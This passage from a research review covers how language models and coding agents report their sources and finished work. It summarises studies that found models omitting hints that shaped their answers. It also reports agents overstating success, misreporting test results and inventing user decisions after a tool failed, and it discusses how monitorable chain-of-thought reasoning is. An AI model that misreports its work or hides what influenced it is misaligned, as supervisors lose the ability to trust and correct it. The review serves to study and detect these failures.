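| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most of the models nearly always wrote "none". GPT-5 mini named the user's guess about two times in three, almost regardless of whether the guess had mattered. Neither pattern helps the user much in judging whether the guess affected the answer. The omissions matter less often than the rates suggest, because wrong guesses influenced these models' answers to only 0.6% to 5.9% of the trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of the questions about misconceptions.

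The rates also depended on the source, so a model's accuracy in reporting its use of one kind of source is a bad guide to its accuracy with another. When the answer appeared in a hidden instruction labelled as an answer key, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the key in 92% of the cases where it influenced the model's response and in none of the cases where it didn't. When a more neutral note appeared in the same place, the model named it in 100% of the cases where it influenced the response and in 96% of the cases where it didn't.

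Some of these errors may come from different readings of the word "depends". A person who already believes that Canberra is Australia's capital might say that their answer "depends" partly on a friend who agreed. Zhou and colleagues told open models to name only information whose removal would change the answer. The models did no better overall, so the wording was not the main problem for them.

### Training a model to name what it used

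Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using a method they call CREDIT. Each model answered questions that came with a user's guess, a retrieved passage, a tool's output, or another AI's answer. The researchers measured each piece's influence by removing it. They rewrote only the last line of the model's answer, so that it named the piece if it had been influential and read "none" if it hadn't. They then fine-tuned each model on its own answers with the corrected last lines.

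After training, the models' balanced accuracy on 105 new trivia questions that included a user's guess rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Qwen3-8B went from failing to mention every guess that influenced its answer to failing to mention 14% of them, but its false attributions rose from 1% to 14%. On the larger set of questions, its balanced accuracy reached 0.79, well above that of the best frontier model. When the researchers shuffled the corrected lines among the training examples, the model scored only 0.50, so learning the format alone does not explain the improvement.

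The simple rule of naming the guess whenever the answer matches it also does well on this test. It scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models seldom adopt a wrong guess unless it influences them. When the answer and the guess agree, this rule can score only 0.50. In these harder cases, three of the trained models scored 0.69 to 0.75 on the larger set, so they have a real but modest ability to distinguish answers taken from the guess from answers reached independently.

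The improvement carried over to some kinds of information absent from training. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose by 0.24 for answers hidden in a question's metadata and by 0.11 for users who claimed to be experts, but by only 0.01 for notes in the system prompt. When trained on users' guesses alone, the model learned to name either the user or nothing, and its score for crediting tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

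Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained models introspect. A model could learn that it usually borrows answers to obscure questions and knows the answers to easy ones, and an outside reader could infer much the same. The comparison that Singh and colleagues recommend would settle whether the models introspect, by giving a different model the question, the guess and the answer and testing how well it predicts the influence. A supervisor who only wants to know which sources mattered may not care, as long as the statements stay accurate on the supervisor's own tasks.

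### Whether written reasoning mentions a hint

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether the chain of thought includes what influenced the answer, experimenters add a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that points to option B. If the model chooses B with the hint but not without it, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

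Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early version of this test in 2023. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same approach to reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), both studies found that models often based their answers on a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Reasoning that omits a hint may still describe steps that the model needed. The same review cites work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't solve the task without it. It also cites evidence that a model sometimes keeps writing its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. For the invoice agent, this makes a long written calculation more trustworthy than a two-line justification of a change that it could have chosen without writing out any reasoning.

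In 2026, Richard Young found that reasoning models acknowledged misleading hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. Training can widen that gap. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to acknowledge, in its reasoning, guesses that had influenced its answer. Its balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the last line of the answer, so a user who sees only the answer doesn't benefit from this improvement.

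No single current rate describes how often reasoning models mention hints. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how the prompt delivers a cue. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI report different ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

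### Claims about finished work

Coding agents end most tasks with a report of what they changed and checked. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports with the records of the work. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with agents. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

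To see what such claims look like, the researchers also collected 339 that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. Some fall into more than one category.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated success | 69% | "Done", when the agent had pushed its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13% | A rise from 6 to 14 pending tasks, when the folder held 10 |
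| Faulty explanation | 12% | A definite cause for silent audio, when no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | "Deployed and healthy", when the health check was of an older version |

In most of these cases the agent had done real work. The one that wrote "Done" had merged the code, and 225 tests had passed. Another agent had tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it. A log of a passing test is therefore evidence that the agent ran the test, but not always that the software works.

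*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found the same difference in a controlled comparison of coding agents. Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps the researcher could check. But on one task, another agent, OpenCode, truthfully reported that its own single test had passed, while its code failed all three of the researcher's hidden tests.

Other studies give very different rates, largely because they count different things. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which also used SWE-chat, found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. To count as severe, an overstatement had to be blatant or have serious consequences, such as untested code going live. Yang and colleagues would count an agent's report that gave the wrong number of pending tasks, but this paper would not count it as severe.

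In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done, and found about 16,000. Inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of these. This figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents' reports are wrong, and it leaves out false reports that nobody noticed.

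Inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, but complaints per message became rarer, so agents didn't necessarily make more false reports. The growth may also partly reflect a move towards command-line agents, for which false reports make up a larger share of complaints. When Tang and colleagues analysed command-line agents and agents inside code editors separately, they found no statistically significant rise in the share for either group.

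### Which reports deserve more trust

Agents' admissions of failure seem to be much more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. With so few reports, the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as 13%, but the difference makes sense, since an agent has little to gain from understating its work.

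Some of the nine reports were wrong because the agent had changed the code after testing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, vouched for a program file that differed from every version it had run. A supervisor can check for this by comparing the times of the last test and the last edit in the log.

The prompt also affects how agents report failure. In the pilot for *Truthgate* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, worked on coding tasks with tests that contradicted each other, so no solution could pass them all. When the prompt forbade editing the tests and told the model to say so if they couldn't all pass, it reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without the instruction to say so, it submitted the work as "done" in 4 of 12 runs, though it disclosed the problem in its report each time. Across 36 runs, it never hid a failure. However, the tasks were short and the evidence of failure was hard to overlook.

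A language model can do much of the work of checking agents' reports against their logs. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. When they had it check each claim against the kinds of error they had identified, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same researchers annotated the records and designed the checks, so the method might do less well on records that someone else had annotated.

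### Mistakes, habits and deception

An agent may give a false report without lying, because it lacked access to the fact it reported. In one SWE-chat session, an agent fixed a missing link on a web page and listed the link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent could not see it. The agent had good reason to expect the link to be there, since it had written the code and the update had gone through, but its claim to have verified the link was false.

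The agent may also have lost information. In a long task, the software may shorten earlier text or pass a summary to a new session, and the agent may then report a plan as if it had carried it out. Tang and colleagues attributed 4% of all complaints to lost context. Almost half of the causes they recorded for inaccurate self-reports were "cannot determine", so the share caused by lost context is unknown.

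Training might teach agents to overclaim. If a grader rewards confident statements that the work is finished without checking the records, training will make such statements more common whether or not they are true. Tang and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results but did not test it. Yang and colleagues cite a related case in which a model trained to simulate the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success. The assurances raised its scores from an AI judge without making its simulations more accurate.

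An agent can also invent a report without any sign that it knows the report is false. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an agent that had to interview a user about product decisions. Its tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty reply all sixteen times. After each empty reply, the agent named in its reasoning a choice the user had supposedly made, and it saved these choices in a file for other agents to follow. The study's judging instructions treat this as severe because the agent had no basis for what it wrote. But the agent's reasoning contained the same false claims as its report, which looks more like confabulation than deceit.

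Calling a false report deliberate requires evidence that the agent had the correct information and that this information affected what it wrote. The clearest evidence is reasoning in which the agent notes that a test failed, followed by a message that the test passed. Even then, the agent might have lost track of the failure before writing the message. If the reasoning contains no such note, deception is still possible, because written reasoning often omits things that influenced the answer.

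Experiments could separate these causes better than transcripts can. An experimenter could show the agent the relevant lines of the log again and ask for a new report. If the new report is accurate, the agent had probably lost the information. If it is still false, the experimenter could vary whether the agent expects anyone to check it. A trained habit should produce much the same claim either way, whereas an agent that overclaims only when it expects no check is adjusting its report to how likely it is to be caught.
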